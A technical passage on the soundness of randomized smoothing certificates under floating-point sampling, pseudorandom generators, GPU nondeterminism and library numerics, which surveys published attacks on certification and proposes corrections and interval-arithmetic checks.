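For b = 24 this limit is 5.77σ. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 100,000 noise vectors of 3,072 numbers each, or about 3 × 10⁸ numbers. A true Gaussian sample lies more than 5.77σ from the mean with probability 8.0 × 10⁻⁹, so about 2.5 of those numbers should fall beyond the limit, but PyTorch produces none in single precision on a CPU.

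| Smallest u₁ | Largest possible noise value | Numbers that should lie beyond it, per CIFAR-10 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 4.71σ | 760 |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 5.77σ | 2.5 |
| 2⁻³² | 6.66σ | 0.008 |
| 2⁻⁵³ | 8.57σ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The first row is a real case. AMD's random-number library for graphics processors includes a half-precision Box–Muller routine that uses 16-bit uniforms.

Whether the missing values matter depends on the sample size. Suppose a base classifier returns class A unless some pixel of the noisy image is more than 5.77σ from the corresponding pixel of an image a. It returns A with probability 0.999975 under exact Gaussian noise around a, but always returns A under the truncated noise. If all 100,000 samples, the default number, return A, the lower bound is 0.99993. This is below the exact probability, so the truncation does not invalidate the bound in this case.

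With a million samples the bound rises to 0.999993, which exceeds the exact probability. The standard procedure then certifies a radius of 4.35σ, but the theorem supports only 4.06σ. With 16-bit uniforms and a classifier whose limit is 4.71σ, the bound is already too high at 100,000 samples, and the procedure certifies 3.81σ where the theorem supports 2.43σ. None of these certificates is false, because these classifiers are more robust than the theorem can prove from p alone, but the theorem does not justify the certified radii.

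### Subtracting the sampler's error

If we can bound the sampler's error, a small correction restores the guarantee. Suppose the program rounds every coordinate of the noisy image to a fixed grid before passing the image to F. Let η be the total variation distance between the distribution of one rounded coordinate under the machine's noise and its distribution under exact Gaussian noise. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

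Two distributions at distance η can be paired so that their samples agree except with probability η. If the coordinates are independent, doing this for all d of them gives two images that differ with probability at most dη. "F returns A" is an event, so its probabilities under the machine's noise and under exact noise also differ by at most dη. The Clopper–Pearson bound p applies to the machine's noise, and p − dη is therefore a lower bound for exact noise. The corrected radius is

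R = σΦ⁻¹(p − dη).

For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 and η = 10⁻⁸, the correction is dη ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. A unanimous vote of 100,000 samples then certifies a radius of 3.72σ, down from 3.81σ. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 coordinates, and the same η reduces the radius to 2.95σ. Reducing η to 10⁻¹⁰ raises it to 3.76σ.

This radius applies to the smoothed classifier with exact noise and a rounding step before F. A certificate for the classifier that the machine implements must also allow for sampler error around the shifted input. The exact probability of A at the shifted input must then exceed 1/2 + dη instead of 1/2, which reduces the radius by a further σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + dη). In the CIFAR-10 example, this further reduction is less than 0.0001σ.

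Box–Muller generates its outputs in slightly dependent pairs, so η has to bound the error of a whole pair. The noise for an image then consists of d/2 independent pairs.

Finding η is the hard part. Truncation at 5.77σ contributes about 8 × 10⁻⁹, which is most of the allowance in the example, and any error in the logarithm or cosine adds to that. Testing the sampler cannot replace a proof, because detecting an error of 10⁻⁸ in the probability of a common event takes on the order of 10¹⁶ samples. Voráček and Hein conclude that users cannot trace the errors of ordinary Gaussian samplers, so they use uniform integers to build a sampler with an error they can bound.

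### Why the comparison needs a grid

Without the rounding step, the correction would be useless. A floating-point sampler has a finite set of possible outputs, and an exact Gaussian sample falls in that set with probability zero. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore 1, the largest possible value. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* also notes that a finite computer cannot represent a sample from a continuous Gaussian.

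Rounding both distributions to the same grid removes this difference, as long as F receives only the rounded values. If F received the unrounded values, its output could depend on whether they belong to the sampler's finite set.

The grid also has to be coarse compared with the arithmetic errors. A small error changes the rounded value only if the noisy pixel is very close to the boundary between two grid cells. Voráček and Hein estimate that with single-precision errors of about 10⁻⁸ and a grid spacing of about 10⁻², this happens with probability around 10⁻⁶ per coordinate. Using η = 10⁻⁶ in the formula above reduces the radius for a unanimous vote to about 2.7σ on CIFAR-10 and about 1.0σ on ImageNet. In half precision the errors are about 10⁻⁴, and Voráček and Hein expect the problem to persist despite the rounding.

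### How floating-point noise broke a proven privacy guarantee

Mironov's 2012 attack shows how much damage such small errors can do. In differential privacy, the privacy budget ε limits how much an answer may reveal about one person. Adding one person's record may change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. An output that is possible with the record but impossible without it violates this limit for every ε.

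Ordinary Laplace noise violates it because of how programs compute the noise, as Mironov explains. They take −λ ln U with a random sign, where U is a uniform random number and λ is the scale of the noise. In floating point, several values of U give the same logarithm, and some values of the logarithm never occur. Adding the true answer shifts this irregular pattern, so the possible outputs for two neighbouring answers overlap only partly.

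He tested true counts of 100 and 101 with λ = 10⁶. The nominal budget of 10⁻⁶ should have made the two cases almost indistinguishable. Yet a single noisy output had a nearly 40% chance of ending in digits that were impossible for one of the counts, which ruled that count out.

Mironov then used this against PINQ, a system designed to provide differential privacy for any query an analyst wrote. He asked how many records began with each possible character. Each answer eliminated about 40% of the wrong counts, so repeating the queries soon left only the correct ones. He then added one more character to each prefix that occurred in the data and started again. In fewer than 1,000 queries he recovered an entire database of 18,000 records, with a total privacy budget below 10⁻⁶. The Gaussian version of the attack, in *Are We There Yet?*, also succeeded against differentially private training of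 deep learning models.

Mironov shows that one obvious repair, rounding the noise to discard its last digits, can make the privacy problem worse. If the noise is always a multiple of 2⁻³² and two true answers differ by 2⁻³³, they have no possible output in common, so one output is enough to tell them apart. Mironov instead adds the noise first and then rounds the sum to a coarse grid, and he proves that this method is private. The method spread slowly. Desfontaines (2023) reports that IBM's library diffprivlib offered it for Laplace noise but had no fix for other distributions.

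### Whether sampler error alone has produced a false certificate

The false certificates that Voráček and Hein present all come from the addition of noise rather than from sampler error alone. They think the sampler's errors are harder to exploit.

An exploit might use the circles on which Box–Muller places pairs of noise values. In single precision, neighbouring circles near radius 3 are about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ apart, several times the spacing of the floating-point numbers there. A CIFAR-10 image uses 1,536 pairs, of which about 17 should have a radius above 3. A base classifier that stored the original image a could subtract it from the noisy image and check whether those pairs lie on permitted circles. Noisy copies of a would pass, and noisy copies of a slightly different image would mostly fail. This is only a calculation, not a working attack, and rounding the noisy image to a coarse grid would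 defeat such an attack.

### Why the random bits must be unpredictable

So far we have assumed that the random bits are perfect. In practice, a pseudo-random generator computes all of them from a seed. α is a probability over those bits, but a fixed seed determines every bit and therefore whether the certificate is true or false.

A designer of F who knows the seed can easily produce a false certificate. The designer computes the 100,100 noise vectors that the standard procedure will add to x and builds an F that returns A on exactly those noisy copies and B everywhere else. The vote for A is unanimous and the procedure certifies 3.81σ, although with fresh noise F would practically never return A. A vendor who runs the certification can also cheat without changing F, by trying many seeds and reporting the best result. If each seed has a 0.001 probability of giving a bound that is too high,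 the probability that at least one of 1,000 seeds does so is 63%.

The total variation correction does not help when the random bits come from a pseudorandom generator. A generator with a 64-bit seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different noise sequences, far fewer than the possible values of the billions of random bits that one certificate uses. The total variation distance between its output and truly random bits is therefore close to 1.

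If a generator is cryptographically secure, no feasible computation can distinguish its output from fair coin tosses without knowing the seed. If the standard procedure produced too high a bound noticeably more often with such a generator than with real coin tosses, running the procedure and checking its bounds against the true probability would distinguish the two, contradicting the generator's security. The failure probability therefore stays close to α, provided that F is a feasible computation and that nobody built the seed into it. The security of generators used in practice is a well-tested assumption but has not been proved.

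Machine-learning libraries usually use fast generators instead. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* explains that Philox passes a counter through a block cipher that its designers deliberately weakened for speed. PCG64, the default in NumPy's newer interface, multiplies a 128-bit number by a constant, adds another constant, and scrambles the result. Voráček and Hein's proof assumes a fair coin, which these generators do not supply, although an ordinary trained network has no obvious way to exploit the patterns in either one.

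### Smoothing with a compromised generator

In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson tested what an attacker could do by altering some of the random bits inside the PCG64 generator, without changing the network or the certification code. The alterations made the noise lopsided or changed how much of it lay in the tails. The researchers certified 500 CIFAR-10 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each at σ = 0.25, and compared the radii with those from the untampered generator.

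The strongest change inflated the radius by more than half for 28% of the images on which both versions predicted the same class. In the most extreme case the radius grew by a factor of 81, but the original radius must have been below 0.01, because the largest radius possible with these settings is about 0.80. The study did not include a search for adversarial examples inside the inflated radii. It relied on an earlier result of Cohen and colleagues, who found adversarial examples for 17% of ImageNet images at 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% at twice the radius.

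The subtler changes were hard to detect. They inflated the radius by more than half for 7% to 9% of the images, with little effect on accuracy. Of the randomness tests from the US standards agency NIST, the three that best detected the tampering did so reliably only on sequences longer than 100,000 bits, though NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100 bits. One altered generator also passed a standard test of whether 5,000 of its converted values were Gaussian.

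A cryptographically secure generator would not prevent this attack if the attacker could alter its output before the conversion to Gaussian noise. Cryptography mainly requires unpredictable bits, while smoothing also requires the converted values to have the right distribution. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson therefore recommend testing the Gaussian values themselves, with several tests and about 100,000 samples. These tests can catch crude manipulation, but they cannot show that η is as small as 10⁻⁸.

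## Rounding inside the base classifier

A neural network performs millions of additions and multiplications to classify one noisy image, and the machine rounds nearly all of the results. These errors can change the network's answer, but they cannot make a smoothing certificate false as long as the same noisy image always produces the same errors. The theorem holds for any function F, so F can be the network as the machine computes it, rounding included. The votes come from this F, and the certificate applies to it, not to the same network in real arithmetic.

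So premise (3) requires F to be fixed, but not accurate. A half-precision network satisfies the premise as well as a double-precision one. If coarse rounding makes the network misclassify more noisy copies, p falls and the radius shrinks, but the certificate remains true.

### Verifiers that work from the weights

Many other certification methods derive a guarantee from the network's weights, treated as real numbers, without running the network on noisy inputs. The same rounding errors break their proofs. In Lipschitz-based certification, the simplest example, the certifier uses the weights to compute a constant L that limits how fast the winning class's lead over another class can shrink as the input moves. If the lead at x exceeds Lε for every other class, no input within distance ε of x can have a different answer in exact arithmetic. The proof does not cover the network the user runs,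 which rounds its calculations.

Voráček and Hein expected rounding errors in such networks to stay very small, because the networks are built to have small Lipschitz constants. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this with a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked correctness proof. For three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and found none when searching at the usual radii with ordinary test images.

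Murray then altered the weights of a network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two almost exactly cancel, and L stays the same. In single precision, the large values cause large rounding errors in the output layer's sums, which the subtraction does not remove. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that distance that the network classifies differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network let Murray refute 370 certificates, 7.9% of those issued. To prevent this, Murray's own certifier adds a bound on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within distance ε.

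Smoothing does not require such a bound. When a program smooths the altered network, it runs the noisy copies through the same single-precision code that produces the errors, so the vote count already reflects the errors. The other three premises must still hold.

### Why the same network can compute different outputs

The argument fails if F changes between certification and use. This happens easily on a GPU, mainly because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. Voráček and Hein give an example in their toy eight-bit format with the numbers 2.375, 3.75 and 3.25, whose exact sum is 9.375. Adding the first two numbers first gives 9, and adding the last two first gives 9.5.

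Each neuron in a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products. A GPU computes parts of this sum in parallel and then combines them, using a routine called a kernel. Different kernels group the terms differently. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), libraries such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS choose a kernel based on the shape of the matrices and the GPU's architecture. The number of images in a batch is one dimension of those matrices, so changing it can change the rounding for every image in the batch. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of language models, treats batch size as the factor that makes results vary on a single GPU.

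Certification and prediction tend to use different batch sizes in randomized smoothing. For CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein ran the noisy copies in batches of 1,000. A deployed classifier that takes a vote of 100 copies would run at most 100 at a time. Its F may therefore differ slightly from the certified one, even on the same machine with the same code.

Changing machines can introduce further differences. NVIDIA does not document how the matrix-multiplication units on its GPUs round, and the rounding changes from one generation to the next. *Accelerating the Mitigation* notes that one device usually repeats its own results, but two architectures are not guaranteed to use the same kernel. *EigenAI* (2026) notes that the deterministic modes of PyTorch and TensorFlow cover only some operations. A team that wants a constant F should therefore also fix the GPU model and library versions, and pad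 every batch to the same size.

Some kernels can give different results on two identical runs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes kernels that combine partial sums in an order that depends on thread scheduling. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) names two more sources of this variation that the frameworks' documentation lists: atomic operations, which let parallel threads update the same sum, and automatic selection among algorithms.

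F is then random, which the theorem allows. Let g(z) be the probability that F returns A on the noisy image z. The Neyman–Pearson argument works for any g with values between 0 and 1, so F doesn't have to return the same class every time it is run on z. But the randomness must be independent from call to call and follow the same distribution in certification and in use. Thread timing depends on what else the GPU is doing, so neither condition is guaranteed. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found that batch-dependent errors are correlated and do not behave like independent Gaussian noise.

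F can also depend on earlier calls without any rounding error. Voráček and Hein give the extreme example of a classifier that switches classes after a million calls. A programming mistake can cause a milder version. Some networks have layers that, in training mode, rescale each image using averages over its batch. If the programmer leaves that mode on, each vote depends on the other copies in the batch, and the Clopper–Pearson bound no longer applies.

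### How often the answers differ

Most rounding differences are too small to change the predicted class. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small single-precision network on a Raspberry Pi through two different software back ends. The outputs differed on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with only the first 15 of the 23 mantissa bits agreeing on average, but the predicted class never changed. They also cite Schlögl and colleagues, who found that a single program produced up to 26 distinct sets of outputs across 75 x86 machines. In related experiments, Schlögl and colleagues constructed images close to a decision boundary, and the predicted class of these images depended on the processor.

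Changing the precision has a much larger effect. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra converted the small network to 8-bit integers, 27 of the 1,000 predictions changed, mostly where the network had been unsure. For two larger networks, tested on 500 ImageNet photographs, 8.0% and 6.8% of the predictions changed. (The 8-bit versions did agree with each other on all the ARM processors tested, because integer sums come out the same in any order unless they overflow.)

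Those figures are for clean images, whereas a certificate depends on noisy copies of one image. In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared single-precision networks with their 8-bit versions on noisy copies at σ = 1. Their upper bound on the share of copies where the two versions gave different answers, averaged over 500 images, was 0.9% for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.6% for an ImageNet network. The true shares may be much lower, because each bound came from only 1,000 copies, and a 99% upper bound from that many would be about 0.5% even if the two versions gave the same answer on every copy.

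### Networks that detect where they are running

Measurements on ordinary networks do not bound the effect of rounding in a network built by a hostile designer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave normally in one computing environment and misclassify almost everything in another. Each contains a detector neuron that adds the same list of numbers for every input image. The list includes a number ω, chosen so that ω ⊕ 1 = ω. This number is 2²⁴ in single precision and 2⁵³ in double precision.

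The simplest detector computes ω + 1 − ω with ω = 2²⁴. Single precision loses the 1 and gives 0, while double precision gives 1. Three other detectors depend on the order of addition. For example, 512 ones followed by ω and −ω give 512 when summed from left to right. If ω comes first and −ω last, every 1 is lost and the total is 0. When a detector gives its trigger value, the network shifts all its class scores by one position, so the highest score lands on the wrong class.

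Szász and colleagues inserted the detectors into an MNIST network with about 98% accuracy. The version designed to fail in single precision classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. They tested the order detectors in eight environments, combining two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. When only the batch size changed, one network running in PyTorch on a GPU had 0.11% accuracy on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten.

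Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the networks with 100 test images. These verifiers reason from the weights, and the researchers list all eight as sound for the real-number network, at least according to their developers. A verifier passed if it certified none of the images.

| What the detector adds up | Sum from left to right | What sets off the wrong answers | Configurations that passed |
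|---|---|---|---|
| ω, 1, −ω | 0 in the precision that ω belongs to | a different precision, or the same one, by design | 0 of 10 |
| fifteen rounds of four ω/4, one 1, four −ω/4 | 0 | an order that gives a nonzero sum | 10 of 10 |
| 512 copies of 2/512, then ω, −ω | 2 | an order that gives 0 | 4 of 10 |
| 512 ones, then ω, −ω | 512 | an order that gives 0 | 0 of 10 |

Verifiers that missed a backdoor reported about 94% to 97% of the images as robust, about the same as for the unaltered network. The last detector did not trigger in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues still count it as a failure, because nobody can easily list every order of addition a complex system might use. They admit that weights as large as ω are easy to notice, but suggest that a designer could spread them over several layers.

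None of the eight verifiers uses randomized smoothing, so the experiments contain no false smoothing certificates, but the consequences for smoothing follow from the design. Suppose an auditor smooths the batch-sensitive network in PyTorch on a GPU, in batches of ten. The votes reflect the network's normal behaviour, and the certificate is true for that F. If the customer then runs the noisy copies one at a time, the network gives wrong answers even when no adversary has changed x. If the auditor had used the customer's configuration, the votes would have gone to the wrong classes and the poor accuracy would have been obvious.

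Szász and colleagues note that verifiers based on interval arithmetic would be sound in a deterministic environment if they followed its exact order of additions, precision and rounding rules. A smoothing program has an advantage over these verifiers because it matches all three automatically by running the deployed code. However, if the certified code differs from the deployed code, the certificate does not cover the deployed code.

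### Subtracting the disagreement

Sometimes the difference is unavoidable, for example when a company certifies a network on a data-centre GPU and ships it on phones. Let F be the certified implementation and F′ the deployed one, and suppose they give different answers on at most a share ρ of the noisy copies of x. Whenever F returns A and F′ does not, the two disagree. Therefore

P(F′ returns A) ≥ P(F returns A) − P(F and F′ disagree) ≥ p − ρ.

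F′ is itself a legitimate base classifier, so the theorem applies to it directly and gives the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p − ρ).

The calculation does not need the disagreement around shifted inputs, because the theorem already covers how F′ behaves there. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies gives p = 0.99993. Subtracting ρ = 0.001 leaves 0.99893, and the radius falls from 3.81σ to about 3.07σ. The same ρ reduces the radius very little when the vote is less one-sided.

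| Disagreement ρ | Radius for p = 0.99993 | Radius for p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.81σ | 1.282σ |
| 0.0001 | 3.58σ | 1.281σ |
| 0.001 | 3.07σ | 1.276σ |
| 0.01 | 2.32σ | 1.227σ |

Ugare and colleagues prove this correction and use it to save time when someone modifies a network that already has certificates. Their program stores the random seeds and F's answers from the original run. It then regenerates some of the same noisy copies, runs F′ on them and counts the disagreements. An upper Clopper–Pearson bound computed from that count gives ρ. Unlucky sampling can make either p or ρ wrong, so their failure probabilities are added, giving 0.002 if each is 0.001. Reusing noise for both estimates is valid because adding the failure probabilities does not require independence.

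Bounding a small disagreement takes far fewer samples than bounding a probability near one half. For an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, the method reached the same average radius as certifying from scratch in 0.71 hours instead of 2.91. On ImageNet the speedups were smaller, at 1.24 and 1.33 times. When p is close to 1, the program certifies F′ from scratch because the subtraction would not help.

Showing that ρ is at most 0.001, with a failure probability of 0.001, requires F and F′ to agree on every one of about 6,900 noisy copies. If they agree on all 100,000 copies of a unanimous vote, the bound on ρ is 0.00007 and the radius for F′ is 3.64σ.

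### Counting only the votes that agree

Running both implementations on every copy avoids even that loss. The program counts a vote for A only if F and F′ both return A. The probability that both return A is no greater than the probability that F does or the probability that F′ does, so a lower bound on it is valid for each implementation. If both return A on all 100,000 copies, both get the full radius of 3.81σ with a failure probability of 0.001. If F returns A on every copy but F′ returns a different class on 100 of them, the joint count is 99,900 and both get a radius of about 3.00σ.

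The joint count also gives a guarantee when the deployed system switches between implementations. Define G(z) = 1 if every implementation on a list returns A for the noisy image z, and 0 otherwise. G is a fixed function if each implementation on the list is. Applying the theorem to G shows that, within the certified radius, more than half of the noisy copies get A from every implementation. The guarantee therefore holds whichever implementation handles each copy, even if the choice depends on the image, the server load or earlier calls. For Voráček and Hein's million-call classifier, the list would hold its early and late versions, which never agree, so the program would abstain.

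This method runs the network on each copy once for every implementation on the list, and the guarantee covers only the implementations included in the count. For an ordinary network, a new GPU model or batch size would probably change few votes, and the auditor can measure how many with a fresh sample. For an untrusted network, the auditor has to test every configuration the customer will use, because a detector like those of Szász and colleagues could change every vote in an untested configuration.

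## Computing the confidence bound and the radius

Once the base classifier has labelled every noisy copy, the program computes the certificate from only four numbers: the count k of votes for class A, the sample size n, the failure probability α and the noise level σ. Premise (4) requires that neither the lower bound p nor the radius be too high. Errors at this stage are the easiest in the procedure to control, because the calculation is short and a program can check the result.

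### The bound as a quantile

Write T(p) for the probability of k or more successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p:

T(p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. As p goes from 0 to 1, T(p) rises from 0 to 1, so it equals α at exactly one point, which is the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. A unanimous vote has a simple formula for that point, but for most other counts a program has to find it numerically.

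Libraries compute the Clopper–Pearson bound using the beta distribution. If we draw n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and call each one that is at most p a success, then at least k successes occur exactly when the k-th smallest number is at most p. The k-th smallest number follows the beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, so T is that distribution's cumulative distribution function. The bound is therefore the distribution's α-quantile, the value that a draw from it falls below with probability α.

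To prove that the bound fails with probability at most α, let q be the true probability of A, and let k* be the smallest count for which the computed bound exceeds q. The bound can fail only if the count is at least k*. If the true probability were equal to the bound computed at k*, the count would reach k* with probability α. Since q is lower than that bound, the count reaches k* with probability less than α.

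This argument requires only that T(p) be at most α for the p computed at each count. A program can verify this regardless of how the library found p.

### What the code does

The public code of Cohen and colleagues uses Python libraries for both calculations. For the bound, it calls `proportion_confint` from statsmodels with the option `beta` and keeps the lower end of the interval. That function returns a two-sided interval and splits the stated error probability equally between the two sides, so the code passes 2α to get a one-sided bound that fails with probability α. Passing α by mistake would be safe, but it would reduce the radius for a unanimous vote of 100,000 from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. For the radius, the code calls SciPy's `norm.ppf`, which computes Φ⁻¹(p), and multiplies the result by σ. Microsoft published a version of the code that imports the same two functions.

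Both functions work in double precision, where neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart. They also introduce approximation errors, and neither has a proven error bound. Whether these errors matter depends on how much error a certificate can tolerate.

### How an error in p moves the radius

Since Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) = p, differentiating both sides gives the rate at which the radius changes with p:

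dR/dp = σ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)),

where φ is the normal density, the height of the bell curve. In the tail the curve is low, so the radius is most sensitive when the vote is nearly unanimous.

| Lower bound p | Radius | Change in radius per unit of p | Effect of an error of 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 5.7σ | 0.0000002σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 38σ | 0.000001σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 300σ | 0.000009σ |
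| 0.99993 (100,000 unanimous votes) | 3.81σ | 3,600σ | 0.0001σ |
| 0.999993 (1,000,000 unanimous votes) | 4.35σ | 32,000σ | 0.001σ |

Storing p in single precision causes an error of at most 3 × 10⁻⁸. In double precision, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ in p changes the radius by about 4 × 10⁻¹³σ when all 100,000 votes agree. Even if a library were wrong in the tenth decimal place of p, the radius would change by less than a millionth of σ.

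### Why a small error only changes α

The radius formula has no safety margin. However, if the library returns a value p̃ slightly above the correct p, then p̃ is the correct Clopper–Pearson bound for a slightly larger failure probability, α′ = T(p̃).

To see how much larger, compare the terms of T(p̃) with those of T(p). Replacing p by p̃ multiplies the term for j successes by (p̃/p)ʲ and by a second factor that is at most 1. No term grows by more than (p̃/p)ⁿ, so

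α′ ≤ α(p̃/p)ⁿ.

With n = 100,000 and p above 1/2, the single-precision error raises α from 0.001 to at most 0.001006. The double-precision error of 10⁻¹⁶ raises it by at most two parts in 10¹¹. For a unanimous vote, α doubles only if p is too high by 7 × 10⁻⁶.

The same reasoning applies to an overstated radius. A radius of r̃σ is correct for the probability Φ(r̃), which is the correct bound for some α′. The failure argument above still holds if α is replaced by the largest α′ over all counts. So a user who knows that the library's error in p never exceeds 5 × 10⁻⁸ can run the code with α = 0.00099 and correctly report α = 0.001. For a unanimous vote of 100,000, this reduces the radius by only 0.0004σ.

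### Errors large enough to matter

Low precision can produce an infinite radius, because p can round to 1 and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. In half precision the largest number below 1 is about 0.9995, so every p above 0.99976 rounds to 1. This happens when about 28,300 copies vote unanimously, and the standard sample has 100,000. Many networks use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only seven mantissa bits, in which about 3,500 unanimous votes are enough. Single precision needs about 230 million unanimous votes, and double precision more than 10¹⁷. The ordinary code is safe because it calls double-precision routines on the CPU. A programmer who moves the calculation onto the graphics card, in whatever format the network uses, could certify that no alteration of any size changes the answer.

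A library routine can also fail outright, returning either a wrong value from a faulty branch of its code or NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number". Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a program that abstains if p is below 1/2 and otherwise issues a certificate will issue one when p is NaN. A program that certifies only if p is above 1/2 will abstain.

Formulas applied to p after the Clopper–Pearson step can do more damage than rounding. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, smooth a model that answers questions about images, and use a second model to sort the answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. If the second model puts an answer in the wrong one of two classes with probability e, and q is the Clopper–Pearson bound computed from its verdicts, they correct the bound to

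p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

For a unanimous vote with q = 0.99993 and e = 0.01, the formula gives p = 1.01, which is not a valid probability. The formula is valid when e is the exact error rate, but a unanimous vote of 100,000 would then almost never happen. A cautious overestimate of e makes p too high, often without pushing it above 1, where the error would be obvious. For example, if the second model never errs and q = 0.9, setting e = 0.01 gives p = 0.908 instead of 0.9. Seferis and colleagues also prove that q remains a valid lower bound for any error rate below 1/2, provided q is above 1/2, so a user who is unsure of e can safely use q without the correction.

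Their algorithm also uses the same sample to pick class A and to count its votes, whereas the standard procedure draws a fresh sample for the count. With two classes, the usual proof then guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 2α, rather than α. This change is far larger than any that rounding error in double precision can cause.

### A check that makes this step sound

A program can remove its dependence on the libraries by treating their results as guesses:

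1. Take the library's p. Compute an upper bound on T(p), using exact fractions or interval arithmetic.
2. If the upper bound exceeds α, lower p slightly and compute it again. Continue until it is at most α.
3. Take the library's value of Φ⁻¹(p) as a guess for r. Compute an upper bound on Φ(r).
4. If that exceeds p, lower r slightly and try again.
5. Return σr, rounded down.

If a guess is too high, the check fails and the program lowers the guess. A guess that is too low makes the certificate smaller than necessary but still valid.

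Suppose 99,998 of 100,000 noisy copies go to A, with α = 0.001. To eight decimal places, the library's bound is 0.99988772. T(p) is the probability of at most two misses in 100,000 trials when each trial misses with probability 0.00011228. It comes to 0.0010003, so the check fails, because rounding to eight places happened to raise p. The program lowers the last digit by one, to p = 0.99988771. The probabilities of zero, one and two misses are now

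0.0000133 + 0.0001491 + 0.0008371 = 0.0009995,

and the check passes.

For this p, the library gives Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 3.6896. The program first tests r = 3.6897, where Φ(r) ≈ 0.99988774, which is above p. At r = 3.6896, Φ(r) is just under 0.99988770, which is low enough. The certified radius is therefore 3.6896σ, less than 0.0001σ below the exact value. This loss comes from the short decimals in the example and would be far smaller with all the digits of double precision.

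The upper bound on Φ(r) can come from the series

Φ(r) = 1/2 + φ(r)(r + r³/3 + r⁵/15 + r⁷/105 + …).

The terms of the series are all positive, and each is the previous one multiplied by r² and divided by the next odd number. For r = 3.6896, each term is less than half the previous one once that odd number reaches 29. From then on, the omitted terms add up to less than the last term included, so the program can get an upper bound on the sum by rounding every operation up and adding the last term a second time.

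A program can compute the binomial sum starting from pⁿ, the probability of no misses. When n = 100,000 and p is below about 0.993, however, pⁿ is too small for double precision, and ordinary arithmetic replaces it with zero. This makes the computed T(p) too small, so the program can accept a p it should reject. The sum therefore needs a number format with a wider range of exponents, which arbitrary-precision packages provide.

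For a given n and α, p and r depend only on k. A laboratory that always uses the default settings could check all 50,000 counts above n/2 once and store the results in a table, so the running time of the check would no longer matter. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* similarly encloses the Gaussian probabilities and radii in its worked examples between fractions rounded outwards.

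### The interval-arithmetic theorem

Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit. The sum of [a₁, a₂] and [b₁, b₂] is [a₁ + b₁, a₂ + b₂], and their difference is [a₁ − b₂, a₂ − b₁]. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. If the processor rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up, the true result lies inside the interval. For example, the fraction 1/3 becomes the interval between the closest floating-point numbers below and above it.

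*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) proves a general theorem about certificates computed with interval arithmetic. Suppose a certification method is sound in real arithmetic and computes its radius by a chain of operations, each with an interval version that encloses the true result. Running the chain on intervals gives a lower and an upper limit for the radius, and the theorem states that the lower limit is a sound radius. The proof is by induction along the chain. If the intervals going into an operation contain the correct values, so does the interval coming out. The final interval therefore contains the correct radius, so its lower limit cannot exceed that radius.

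Jin and colleagues tested this on linear classifiers with up to 100 random weights. A linear classifier assigns a class according to the sign of w·x + b, and its exact robust radius is the distance to the boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖. When they computed both the radius and the distance between the two inputs in ordinary floating point, they found an input inside the radius with the opposite class for about half of the classifiers in the higher dimensions. The share fell to about 5% when they replaced the computed distance with a guaranteed upper bound. It fell to zero for both ways of computing the distance when they computed the radius with the Python library PyInterval and kept the lower limit.

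Jin and colleagues show that the simpler method of subtracting a small fixed margin from the radius is unsound in general, because the error depends on the data and on the number of operations. In a linear classifier with extreme weights, the error reached about 1,000. Their objection is much weaker for the last step of smoothing, which uses the same four numbers however large the image or the network is. A fixed allowance in α is enough for that step if someone has proved a bound on the library's error, whereas the check above works without such a bound.

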